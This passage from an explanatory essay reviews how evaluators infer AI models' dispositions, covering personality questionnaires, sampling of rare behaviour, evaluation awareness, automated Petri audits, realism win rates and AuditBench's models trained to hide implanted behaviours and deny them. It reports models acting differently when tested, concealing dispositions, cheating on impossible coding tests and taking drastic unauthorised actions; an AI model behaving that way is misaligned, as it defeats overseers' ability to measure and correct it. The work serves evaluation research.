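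Jeong's tests separate causes in a similar way. To measure how sensitive a model is to its surroundings, Jeong mentions a hospital or a boardroom without telling the model to act as a doctor, because a change of style in response to an instruction would show obedience, which Jeong measures separately. The obedience tests first check that the model can follow the instruction, so that inability isn't mistaken for independence.

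One of Jeong's results shows how a good score can come from an unexpected cause. Llama 3.1 without its later training scored a perfect 1.00 for withstanding false premises, compared with 0.97 for the trained version. According to Jeong, it ignored the premises rather than recognizing them as false, and its performance fell to 0.17 when the tasks became more complex. Scripts scored the replies by counting keywords and applying fixed rules. A person reading the replies would probably have noticed the difference.

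A model's firmness about its opinions may also be poor evidence of how well it handles false factual premises. Across Jeong's nine models with later training, the two tendencies correlate only about 0.07. Gemma 2 abandoned its opinion every time a simulated user pressed it, yet it coped well with false premises (0.93). Qwen3 never abandoned an opinion through five rounds of pressure, but it coped worst with false premises (0.81).

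The role a model plays is another possible cause. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 act as a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics store or a customer. Some prompts specified a Big Five trait, and some asked for an emotional or rational style. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the personality expressed in each of 1,080 English and 1,080 Japanese dialogues.

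When the prompt named no trait, the same model seemed more conscientious as a salesperson or customer and more open as a chat partner. In the English dialogues without a prescribed style, the role explained 42% of the variance in openness ratings, while an instruction to be highly open explained 25%. For neuroticism, the corresponding instruction explained 93%. People rarely want a nervous salesperson, so hardly any role produces neurotic text by itself, and such text is strong evidence of a cause other than the role. Almost any sales conversation calls for organized, responsible replies, so those replies are poor evidence that the model is conscientious.

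These ratings are model judges' impressions, and Nagao and colleagues don't treat them as measures of true personality. A second model judge's ratings correlated strongly with the first's for neuroticism (0.90) but much less for agreeableness (0.50).

### Whether human trait words fit

Observers who judge an AI system by the cues they use for people also borrow the words for human traits. "Extraverted" is useful for describing people because sociability, assertiveness and energy tend to go together, so someone who sees one can expect the others. If these qualities don't go together in AI systems, an observer who calls a chatty model extraverted will make false predictions about its other behavior.

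In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023, published in conference proceedings in 2025), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues tested whether personality questionnaires have *measurement invariance*, which means that a given level of a trait leads to the same pattern of answers in every group. Without it, the same score can mean different things for a person and a model.

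Their first test used pairs of opposites. Good questionnaires include direct items, such as "I am extraverted", and reversed ones, such as "I am introverted". On a scale from 1 to 5, researchers flip the reversed answers by subtracting them from 6. They can then calculate a respondent's bias toward agreeing:

agree bias = average score on direct items − average flipped score on reversed items

A consistent extravert might answer 5 to the direct item and 1 to the reversed one. The reversed answer flips to 5, so the bias is 0. Someone who fully agrees with everything answers 5 to both, which gives scores of 5 and 1 after flipping, a bias of 4. Among about a million people who had taken the test online, the average bias was close to zero. GPT-4's bias was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of the people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had a bias of about 1.5. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the models'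 bias may come from training on the preferences of raters who like agreement. If so, a model's agreement that it is outgoing may mostly be evidence of a tendency to agree.

For the second test, the models answered a 60-item questionnaire in the role of 100 short personas, such as a vegan who practices yoga and works in marketing. When people answer the questionnaire, the items fall into five clear groups, one for each trait. None of the three models reproduced this structure.

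Llama 2's answers fit the five-trait model very badly, but standard reliability statistics did not show this. In one setup, the answers had an average reliability of 0.94, higher than the human figure of 0.87. High reliability here means only that answers to different items rise and fall together, which could happen for reasons unrelated to the trait.

These results are less decisive than they look. The models are old, and the variation came from personas, so the study doesn't show whether the Big Five describe differences between models. Human answers also fell short of 0.95, the usual standard for acceptable fit. When Sühr and colleagues tested each trait as a single factor, the fit was about as good for GPT-4 as for people (0.78 and 0.79). Splitting each trait into three narrower parts raised the human fit to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's to 0.55.

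Later work extends the criticism. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff gave 56 models both questionnaires and behavioral tasks, and their paper's title states their conclusion: *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, checked models' answers to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for tests designed specifically for AI.

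One such design, proposed by Jeong, replaces the Big Five with four dimensions of "temperament". Jeong prefers this word because a model's tendencies are already set when its training ends, whereas human personality keeps developing.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reactivity | How much replies change when the phrasing or setting changes but the task does not |
| Compliance | How far the model departs from its own position or habits under instruction or pressure |
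| Sociality | How much attention it gives to relationships without an instruction to do so |
| Resilience | How well its work holds up under overload, contradictions and false premises |

People who deploy models need to know what these dimensions describe, and Jeong measures them mostly through behavior. But there is not yet good reason to trust them more than the human terms. Jeong tested ten small models and calls the dimensions largely independent because no correlation between them exceeded 0.42 in size among the nine models with later training. The strongest correlation, −0.41 between reactivity and resilience, could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.84 to 0.35 because it is based on only nine models. Jeong also sorts models into types with four-letter codes, and moving the cutoffs by 0.05 would reclassify two or three of the ten models.

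The new terms designed for AI also share a weakness with old ones such as "extraverted", which is that they can group behaviors that don't go together. "Compliance" covers following formatting instructions and giving in on opinions, which were unrelated in Jeong's own data. "Resilience" covers coping with overload and withstanding false premises, and models that did better at one tended to do worse at the other (a correlation of −0.48, again from nine models). Zhao and colleagues' style factors at least start from behaviors that did go together.

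There is also a good case for keeping human trait words. Developers, evaluators and users already understand them, and a model trained on human text will have learned many of the same associations. Han and colleagues' agreeable agents both talked warmly and made concessions, so "agreeable" can be a reasonably good summary of how a model behaves when it is playing a character. A failed questionnaire also doesn't show that models lack traits. Sühr and colleagues allow that models may have something worth calling personality, but argue that researchers have to establish any similarity to people case by case.

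Narrow human terms are less risky than broad ones because they imply less about a model's other behavior. An evaluator who calls a model "agreeable", rather than writing that "it apologizes often", also has to show that it gives in when users object.

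## How much behavior, and from which situations

An evaluator can learn whether a model gives in to objections only from transcripts in which users object. Ten conversations with stubborn users might answer the question, which a thousand without an objection could not. Psychologists distinguish the quantity of information (how much of a person's behavior the judge has seen) from its quality (how much that behavior reveals about the trait).

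### What more observation adds

The quickest judgments rest on *thin slices*, samples of behavior that last from a few seconds to about five minutes. In 2007, Dana Carney, Randall Colvin and Judith Hall had judges rate people from video clips of different lengths. According to the W. W. Norton chapter on accuracy, five seconds allowed some accuracy on extraversion, conscientiousness and intelligence, but judges needed at least several minutes for neuroticism, openness and agreeableness.

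In a later online experiment, 431 people judged strangers' personalities from clips of 30 seconds or one, three or five minutes. At every length, they could tell to some extent how the strangers differed from each other, but longer clips did not make them more accurate overall. Accuracy rose with clip length for extraversion and fell for openness.

Melinda Blackman and David Funder tested longer periods in 1998. Their judges watched between one and six five-minute tapes of a person in conversation.

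| | After 5 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the target's self-description | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Agreement among judges | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Only the first increase was statistically significant. The W. W. Norton chapter's explanation is that judges start from shared stereotypes, so they agree early even when they are wrong, and later replace the stereotypes with what they have seen. If the same holds for transcripts, agreement among evaluators who have each read one conversation doesn't show that they have read enough.

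People who know the target well judge personality more accurately than strangers do, which psychologists call the acquaintanceship effect. Funder and Colvin (1988) had about 150 undergraduates describe themselves, and had each student described by two close acquaintances and by two strangers who had only seen the student in one videotaped interaction. The strangers did better than chance, but the acquaintances agreed much more closely with each other and with the students. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled data on 44,178 targets from 263 samples and found that accuracy increased with how often the judge and target interacted. Closeness also mattered, most for neuroticism and openness and least for extraversion.

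Colvin and Funder found in 1991 that acquaintances had no advantage over strangers in predicting how a person would behave in a laboratory situation similar to one the strangers had watched on tape for only about five minutes. A programmer who has used a model every day for a year may therefore be no better at predicting its next customer-service conversation than someone who has just read a few such conversations. The programmer's experience should help more in predicting how the model behaves across many kinds of work.

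Letzring, Wells and Funder (2006) varied both the quantity and the quality of the information that judges had about the person they rated. Strangers rated each other on 100 descriptions of personality, and the researchers compared these ratings with a combination of self-ratings, ratings from acquaintances and ratings from psychological interviewers. Judges who had spent 50 minutes with the person they rated were more accurate than judges who had not interacted with that person, but three hours brought no clear further gain. Strangers who could talk about whatever they liked also judged each other more accurately than those whose situation left less room for conversation.

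Cochran (2017), in *Personality Judgment Accuracy*, asked pairs of students to judge each other after 3 minutes and again after 45. Some pairs discussed personal questions, some cooperated on a task and some competed. Judgments were more accurate after more time and in settings that let people express themselves more freely. Cochran measured accuracy against the students' self-descriptions, so some of the gain may have come from learning how their partners liked to present themselves.

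### Strong and weak situations

Psychologists call a situation strong when social norms are so clear that almost everyone behaves alike, and weak when several responses are acceptable and people choose differently. The W. W. Norton chapter contrasts a bus, where extraverts and introverts both just sit there, with a party, where it is easy to tell them apart. Cochran's example of a strong situation is a funeral, where norms prescribe even the color of people's clothes.

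A weak situation reveals a trait only if the possible responses differ on that trait. A party is a good place to judge sociability but a poor one to judge how carefully someone keeps accounts. Psychologists use the term *trait activation* when a situation gives people an occasion to express a particular trait. In one experiment, judges who watched people give a short speech on camera rated their neuroticism more accurately than judges who saw them in a relaxed setting.

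Much routine coding work is a strong situation, meaning one in which most agents behave alike. Suppose a developer asks an agent to correct a misspelled variable name and rerun the tests. Nearly every competent agent will make the same edit and report that the tests pass. There are many acceptable ways to word the report, so the transcript may reveal something about the agent's style. But it is poor evidence of honesty, because the agent had nothing to gain by lying.

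A request to make a shop's checkout page faster leaves an agent many choices. One agent might compress a few images, another might rewrite the payment code, and a third might first ask which pages customers complain about. An evaluator can learn something about caution and initiative from these choices. To learn about honesty, the evaluator needs a task that gives the agent a reason to be dishonest. For example, the developer may demand a passing test by noon when a real fix would take a day. The agent can say so or quietly weaken the test.

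Some invented figures illustrate the difference. An evaluator thinks it equally likely that an agent is of a dishonest type or an honest type, which fake results at these rates:

| | Dishonest type | Honest type |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Task under pressure | 30% | 2% |

After twenty routine transcripts with no faked results, the probability that the agent is dishonest falls only from 50% to about 48%. Twenty clean transcripts from situations that put the agent under pressure would reduce it to about 0.1%. Just one would reduce it to 42%, which would otherwise take nearly 70 routine transcripts.

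Misconduct, however, is more revealing in a strong situation. With the same figures, one faked result in a routine task raises the probability that the system is dishonest to 98%, compared with 94% for one faked under pressure. Similarly, joking at a funeral reveals more about a person than joking at a party. Routine transcripts are therefore worth searching for misconduct, but finding none is only weak evidence of honesty.

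More pressure does not always make a task more revealing. If the developer orders the agent to weaken the test, most agents that follow instructions will do it, so the situation is strong again and the evaluator learns mainly that the agent is obedient.

Situations that reveal more behavior can also be harder to compare fairly. According to the W. W. Norton chapter, some research finds that unstructured job interviews are better for judging personality than rigidly scripted ones. But if two models have free conversations with different users, an evaluator can't tell whether the models or the users caused a difference in behavior. One solution is to begin every conversation with the same open-ended request and let the model choose how to proceed.

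### Putting limits on a task

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose a model that makes it possible to state how much a task can reveal about a disposition. They place each system on a scale from −3 to +3 for a given propensity. For risk aversion, −3 means always preferring the biggest possible prize, +3 means always preferring certainty, and 0 means having no systematic preference. Each task has a lower and an upper limit on this scale, and a system is likely to succeed if its position lies between them.

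A language model, GPT-4.1, sets the limits. It reads the task and a description of each level, then identifies the option that an unbiased system would choose. It works downward from 0, checking at each level whether a system with that much bias would still choose this option more than half the time. The lower limit is the last level that passes this check. It finds the upper limit in the same way, working upward from 0.

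The probability of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the system's position, *l* and *u* are the task's limits, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first curve lowers the probability when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second lowers it when the system has too much. The steepness *a* determines how sharply success falls off near the limits. If *r* is half the distance between the limits, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add e^(1/r) − 1 to a starting value of *a*, which makes the curves steeper for narrow intervals. They then set A to 1 / σ(ar)², using the adjusted *a*. As a result, the probability is exactly 1 in the middle of the interval and roughly one half at each limit.

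In one of their questions about risk, a researcher can apply for a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The gamble is worth about $387 on average, so the first option is best. GPT-4.1 gave this question limits of −1 and +3. With a starting steepness of 1, the adjusted *a* is about 1.65, A is about 1.08, and the formula gives these probabilities of choosing the $500:

| System's position | Probability |
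|---|---|
| +1, the middle of the interval | 100% |
| 0, no bias | 90% |
| −1, the lower limit | 54% |
| −2.79, the estimate for Llama 3.2 without a special prompt | 5% |

In the first two rows, the formula wrongly gives an unbiased system a lower chance of taking the $500 than a mildly risk-averse one, although it has as much reason to take the money. This happens because the peak always lies in the middle of the interval.

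To estimate a system's position, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give it many tasks and find the value of θ that makes its successes and failures most probable. For example, a system that usually succeeds when the limits are −1 and +3 but usually fails when they are 0 and +3 probably lies between −1 and 0.

In this model, a completely uninformative task has no limits, so every system succeeds whatever its position and the result doesn't affect the estimate. A routine coding task would be an example on an honesty scale. At the other extreme, a task might require a position of exactly 0, as an unbiased hiring decision might. Both intervals have their midpoint at 0, so the model needs two limits per task to tell them apart. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replaced the limits with midpoints on one set of questions, their predictions of models' answers got worse in all six comparisons, five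 of them statistically significant.

The method was tested on twelve models with 1,412 multiple-choice questions about four propensities: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. Each model was instructed through system prompts to adopt each of seven levels of a propensity in turn. The requested and estimated levels correlated at 0.90 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. For introversion, the correlation was that high in only 4 of the 12 models.

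The method worked less well for the models' ordinary tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured how well the estimated position explains which questions a model got right, where 1 is a perfect fit. On the risk questions, the fit was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every model under the most risk-averse prompt, but 0.12 or lower for eleven of the twelve without a special prompt. This may be partly because a model with only a mild bias fails few questions, which leaves little to explain. Even so, an evaluator should be cautious about small differences between the estimated positions of unprompted models.

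Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether the propensity limits help predict success on other tasks. They trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, first from 18 ratings of the abilities each question required and then from those ratings plus the limits. The program's score was the chance that it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, adding the limits for answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69.

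On six ordinary benchmarks, including law school and college admission tests, adding the limits made no clear difference when the program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. When it predicted results on a benchmark it had not trained on, there was a small but real gain. The score rose by 0.019 on average and improved for ten of twelve models. This gain supports the limits more than the estimated positions, because the added information was about the tasks.

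In October 2026, Romero and colleagues extended the method to the 28 tendencies in their battery, using 8,376 questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions, each meant to separate two neighboring levels, such as 0 and +1. GPT-5.1 then set limits for each question without seeing the intended ones. Both of its limits matched the intended ones exactly for 30.5% of the questions and were within one level of them for 83.2%.

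Agreement was worst on the questions meant to separate unbiased systems from mildly biased ones, where the exact match was below 9%. GPT-5.1 often judged that a mildly biased system would still choose correctly. Those questions matter most for released models, whose biases are more likely to be mild than extreme. Romero and colleagues did not use the battery to measure any AI system, and they note that there is no ground truth for the limits. The battery provides many test situations, but their value as measures is still unknown.

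### Rare behavior

Averaging over more transcripts soon gives a reliable picture of what a model does often, as the Spearman–Brown formula implies. It takes far more transcripts to rule out behavior that is rare. If an act has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible by the usual standard:

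upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 transcripts, the bound is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of transcripts gives nearly the same answer whenever the number is large.

| Clean transcripts | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 act at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

Suppose an assistant deletes a user's files without permission in one conversation out of 10,000. An evaluator who reads 300 transcripts has a 97% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the assistant then has a million conversations a day, about 100 users a day will lose files.

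These figures assume that the judge recognizes every instance. A judge who misses half of them can rule out only rates above about 2% after 300 apparently clean transcripts. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms. An act that occurs in 1 in 10,000 transcripts will appear in that sample only 0.03 times on average, so almost every flag will be wrong and someone has to check each one.

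The figures also assume that the transcripts are independent, which test transcripts often are not. An evaluator might write 30 scenarios and run each ten times. If a model's behavior depends mostly on the scenario, the ten runs largely repeat each other. A formula like the one for the effective number of judges gives an approximate correction:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

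Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and the correlation is between runs of the same scenario. With 300 transcripts, ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of transcripts is about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. If all runs of a scenario have the same outcome, the effective number is 30 and the bound is 9.5%.

Two models with the same average rate of misbehavior can differ greatly in how easy they are to catch. Suppose one model misbehaves at random in 1% of all conversations. The chance that 300 transcripts miss it is about 5%, however the evaluator spreads them across situations. Another model always misbehaves in one kind of situation out of 100 and never in the rest. If the 300 transcripts cover only 30 of the 100 kinds, chosen at random, the chance of missing it is 70%. To lower that chance, the evaluator would have to cover more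 kinds of situation rather than rerun the same scenarios.

A statistical bound on an AI system's behavior applies only to the mix of conversations the sample came from. Even varied scenarios may come from one person's idea of what could go wrong. If none of them includes an agent discovering that it will be replaced that evening, for example, the sample supports no bound on what the agent would do in that situation.

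Evaluators can learn more from a small sample of prompts by estimating the probability of a behavior instead of counting how often it occurs. A prompt that produces a harmful reply once in 5,000 attempts will almost always look safe if an evaluator tries it once. The evaluator can estimate that probability by sampling the prompt many times or, for a specific reply, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that the highest such probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the number of prompts. They used this trend to forecast behaviors such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Such forecasts still depend on the test prompts resembling those that users will send.

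An evaluator can also create the situations in which a rare act is likely. Suppose the assistant that deletes files does so only when a disk is full and a deadline is close. These conditions occur together in one conversation out of 1,000, and the assistant then deletes files 10% of the time, which gives the overall rate of 1 in 10,000. Thirty conversations with both conditions have a 96% chance of revealing the behavior, compared with 3% for 300 ordinary ones. To convert the result into a rate for real use, the evaluator needs to know how often the two conditions occur together. The evaluator also has to guess correctly what triggers the act and build a scenario that the model does not recognize as a test.

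## Systems that act differently when tested or hide a disposition

Suppose the evaluator builds thirty conversations with a full disk and a close deadline, and the assistant deletes nothing. The evaluator then asks whether it ever deletes files without permission, and it answers no. Four explanations could lie behind this record:

- *No such disposition.* The assistant doesn't delete files without permission.
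- *No trigger.* It does, but only in circumstances the evaluator left out, such as when the user has been away for an hour.
- *Adjustment to the test.* It recognizes the conversations as a test and takes more care than it would in real use.
- *Trained denial.* Its training taught it to deny the habit. This accounts for the answer but not for the thirty clean conversations, so it would have to occur together with a missing trigger or an adjustment to the test.

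Different evidence would favor each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence in its favor |
|---|---|
| No such disposition | No deletions across many kinds of situation, including real use |
| No trigger | Deletions begin when the evaluator changes the circumstances, even in an obvious test |
| Adjustment to the test | Deletions become more common when the same task looks more like real use |
| Trained denial | The assistant deletes files but denies it, and an earlier version admitted it |

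More clean transcripts of the same kind would not help an observer tell a system that lacks a disposition from one that hides it or acts differently when tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Impression management and lying in people

People also behave differently when they know someone is judging them. Most applicants in a job interview try to control how others see them, which psychologists call impression management. It needn't involve lying. An applicant who arrives early and listens politely may really be punctual and polite, but the interviewer can't tell from the interview alone.

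Lying is the better-studied case. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* summarizes a 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, which covered 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

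These judges had no aids or training. *In their own words* attributes part of their difficulty to a truth bias, the tendency to presume that others are honest. This is sensible in daily life, where people mostly tell the truth. At the judges' error rates, a verdict of "lie" is right about 55% of the time if half of all statements are lies, but about 6% of the time if only 5% are.

*Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* points out that the judges' accuracy was reliably above chance, by 0.41 standard deviations. But according to *Deceptively simple … The “deception-general” ability*, an earlier meta-analysis examined 158 possible cues to deception, and even those that predicted lying, such as vocal pitch, did so very weakly. Judges also hardly differed in skill. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* reports that in a later analysis of 247 samples, the reliability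 of differences between judges was only 0.13.

The comparison with AI systems fails because an evaluator can use methods that are unavailable to someone interviewing a person. The evaluator can return to an earlier point in a conversation and ask a different question, without the model remembering the first attempt. They can also question a thousand fresh copies of the model, or examine the network's internal activity while it answers.

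Repetition can make weak evidence much stronger. If 101 verdicts were each right 54% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 79% of the time. But most of that gain disappears if the model gives the same convincing denial every time, because the verdicts then tend to share the same errors.

### How automated audits work

Evaluators now automate much of this questioning. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model tests another. An audit has three stages:

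1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a short description of a scenario and the behavior to look for.
2. An *auditor* model invents the details and plays everyone except the target. It writes the target's standing instructions, sends the user's messages and makes up the results of the target's tool calls. It can also go back and try another approach.
3. A *judge* model scores the transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

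In a pilot with 14 models and 111 seed instructions, some models tried to report wrongdoing they found in a fictional company's files. Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the company's leaders were not involved. Some models also tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. These variations suggest that the models were partly following the pattern of a familiar story, though a reader of a single transcript might have credited the model with a concern for public safety.

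A Petri score, like other summary rates, depends on the mix of test situations, which Anthropic describes as largely arbitrary. The score is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model misbehaves.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models work as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% without written reasoning and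 17.1% with it.

A model can mention that it might be in a test without believing that it is. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. The number of mentions also depends on what the transcript includes. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning.

Souly and colleagues also asked models directly. They showed models two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. Separately, they asked about a single conversation after it had ended. When the simulation reproduced ordinary coding tasks, the best model picked out the test only 62% of the time, close to chance. Models were much better at recognizing the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high.

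Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment, such as implausible tool results, from awareness that comes from the task itself. A better simulation can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable. The second kind distorts the results less if real tasks of the same kind make the model equally suspicious, because it would then behave similarly in both. But a model that meets such tasks only in tests may behave differently when given a real one.

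Asking and counting can give opposite results. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized a test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Counting only mentions would make the newer model seem less aware of tests. Low counts elsewhere are similarly hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies to one benchmark, across six open-weight models, but the models may have recognized more than they wrote. Asking a model whether it is being tested can overstate its awareness, because the question itself can raise a possibility that the model had not considered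 during the task.

Researchers have therefore looked inside the network for signs that a model recognizes a test. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. In audits that did not mention testing, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model wrote nothing about a test. In one audit, it refused to help buy enriched uranium and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the tool described the exchange as a safety evaluation. In real coding sessions, about 0.3% of some 2,700 turns showed unspoken awareness.

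Anthropic also weakened the internal patterns associated with testing in an early version of the model. Misaligned behavior rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is direct evidence that recognizing a test can improve some of a model's behavior.

Such internal measurements may not be accurate. Anthropic's second method, a simpler classifier, agreed only weakly with the first. To check such measurements against a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the network's earlier activity, using ten simple classifiers, 22 measures based on translating the activity into words, and a model trained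 to answer questions about the activity. None was reliably better than chance.

The symbol is itself an imperfect criterion, because it may partly indicate that a question looks like an exam question. The model added it to 99.7% of answers on a general-knowledge exam, but to only 5.0% of answers on a benchmark of harmful requests and 14.8% of replies to real users. Donnelly and colleagues also did not test Anthropic's main tool. Their results are still a reason to treat any single estimate of unspoken awareness with caution.

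### Making tests look more like real use

If a model behaves well only because it recognizes tests, a more realistic test should reveal more of its ordinary behavior. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that asks the auditor to rewrite implausible messages before the target model sees them, and revised the existing seed instructions. Across Claude models, the rate at which the target voiced awareness of being tested fell by a median of 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the revised instructions and 47.3% with both. Anthropic worked only on voiced awareness and had no firm evidence of the effect on unspoken awareness.

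As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked opportunities that were harder to spot among the new scenarios' routine material. A more realistic test can therefore make a model look better by failing to trigger the disposition.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a measure called the realism win rate. A model judge compares one transcript from a test with one from real use and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test, which would be 50% if the judge could not distinguish them.

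In 50 audits, an auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix code when one of the tests was impossible to pass honestly. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which Sonnet 4.5 cheated did not change significantly. Recognizing the test may have had little influence on whether it cheated, or the scenarios may still have been too easy to recognize as tests.

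The same materials left the win rate near 0% in a scenario where the model learned it would be shut down. A more plausible story raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to that story raised it to 19.3%. The judge also doubted real conversations if they involved harmful requests, so even a perfect simulation of such a request might score below 50%.

The win rate also depends on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. Menon tested the measure in 2026 on ten test transcripts and ten real ones, and found that Sonnet 4.5 favored whichever transcript came second. Moving the test transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. With Opus 4.5 as the judge, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Alternating the order keeps this bias from favoring either transcript, but a judge that always picked the second one would then give a win rate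 of 50%, the same as if the tests were perfectly realistic.

Menon also had the judges rate each transcript on its own. Every test transcript scored at or below every real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, with the order balanced, the win rate was 28–45% with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 4.4–7% with Opus 4.5. Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5, so their 32.8% win rate may overstate how realistic the audits were. The improvement they reported is more trustworthy, because they used the same judge before and after, and two other measures also improved.

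In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two further methods. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the target suggests how to make them more realistic and picks the best. For coding tasks, the researchers also ran the target inside the harness that real users have, such as Claude Code. Each target judged its own audits against real transcripts, with these win rates:

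| Target | All scenarios: standard audit | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios: standard audit | With real harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining the two methods gave the highest win rate for every target in coding scenarios, but the rate for GPT-5.5 was still only 9%. Differences between targets partly reflect how well each one judges. In a separate experiment, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked standard audits more realistic than real conversations 66% of the time.

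More realistic audits also raised scores for concerning behavior in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and lowered them in GPT-5.5. But the refined audits were also subtler and longer, and put less pressure on the target, so the higher scores don't show that the first three models had been behaving better because they recognized the tests. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harm that arose gradually within routine work. GPT-5.5 had mostly scored badly for drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, and the refined audits no longer provoked them. To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers would have to change how realistic a scenario seems without changing the model's task.

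### AuditBench: finding implanted behaviors

None of these audits can show how many dispositions the auditor missed, because nobody knows which dispositions a released model hides. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by implanting known dispositions in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The versions cover every combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger, such as giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

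Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before the training against confession, the models trained on conversations confessed in about 9% of attempts and those trained on documents in about 51%. The stronger form of that training reduced the rates to about 1% and 2%, respectively. The models still showed the behavior they had learned, so they are clear cases of trained denial.

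An investigating agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. With 16 runs per model and tool, the success rates included:

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues pieces of text outside the chat format, in batches | 58.0% |
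| The model writes the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| The agent supplies the first words of the model's replies, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Replies after researchers push internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

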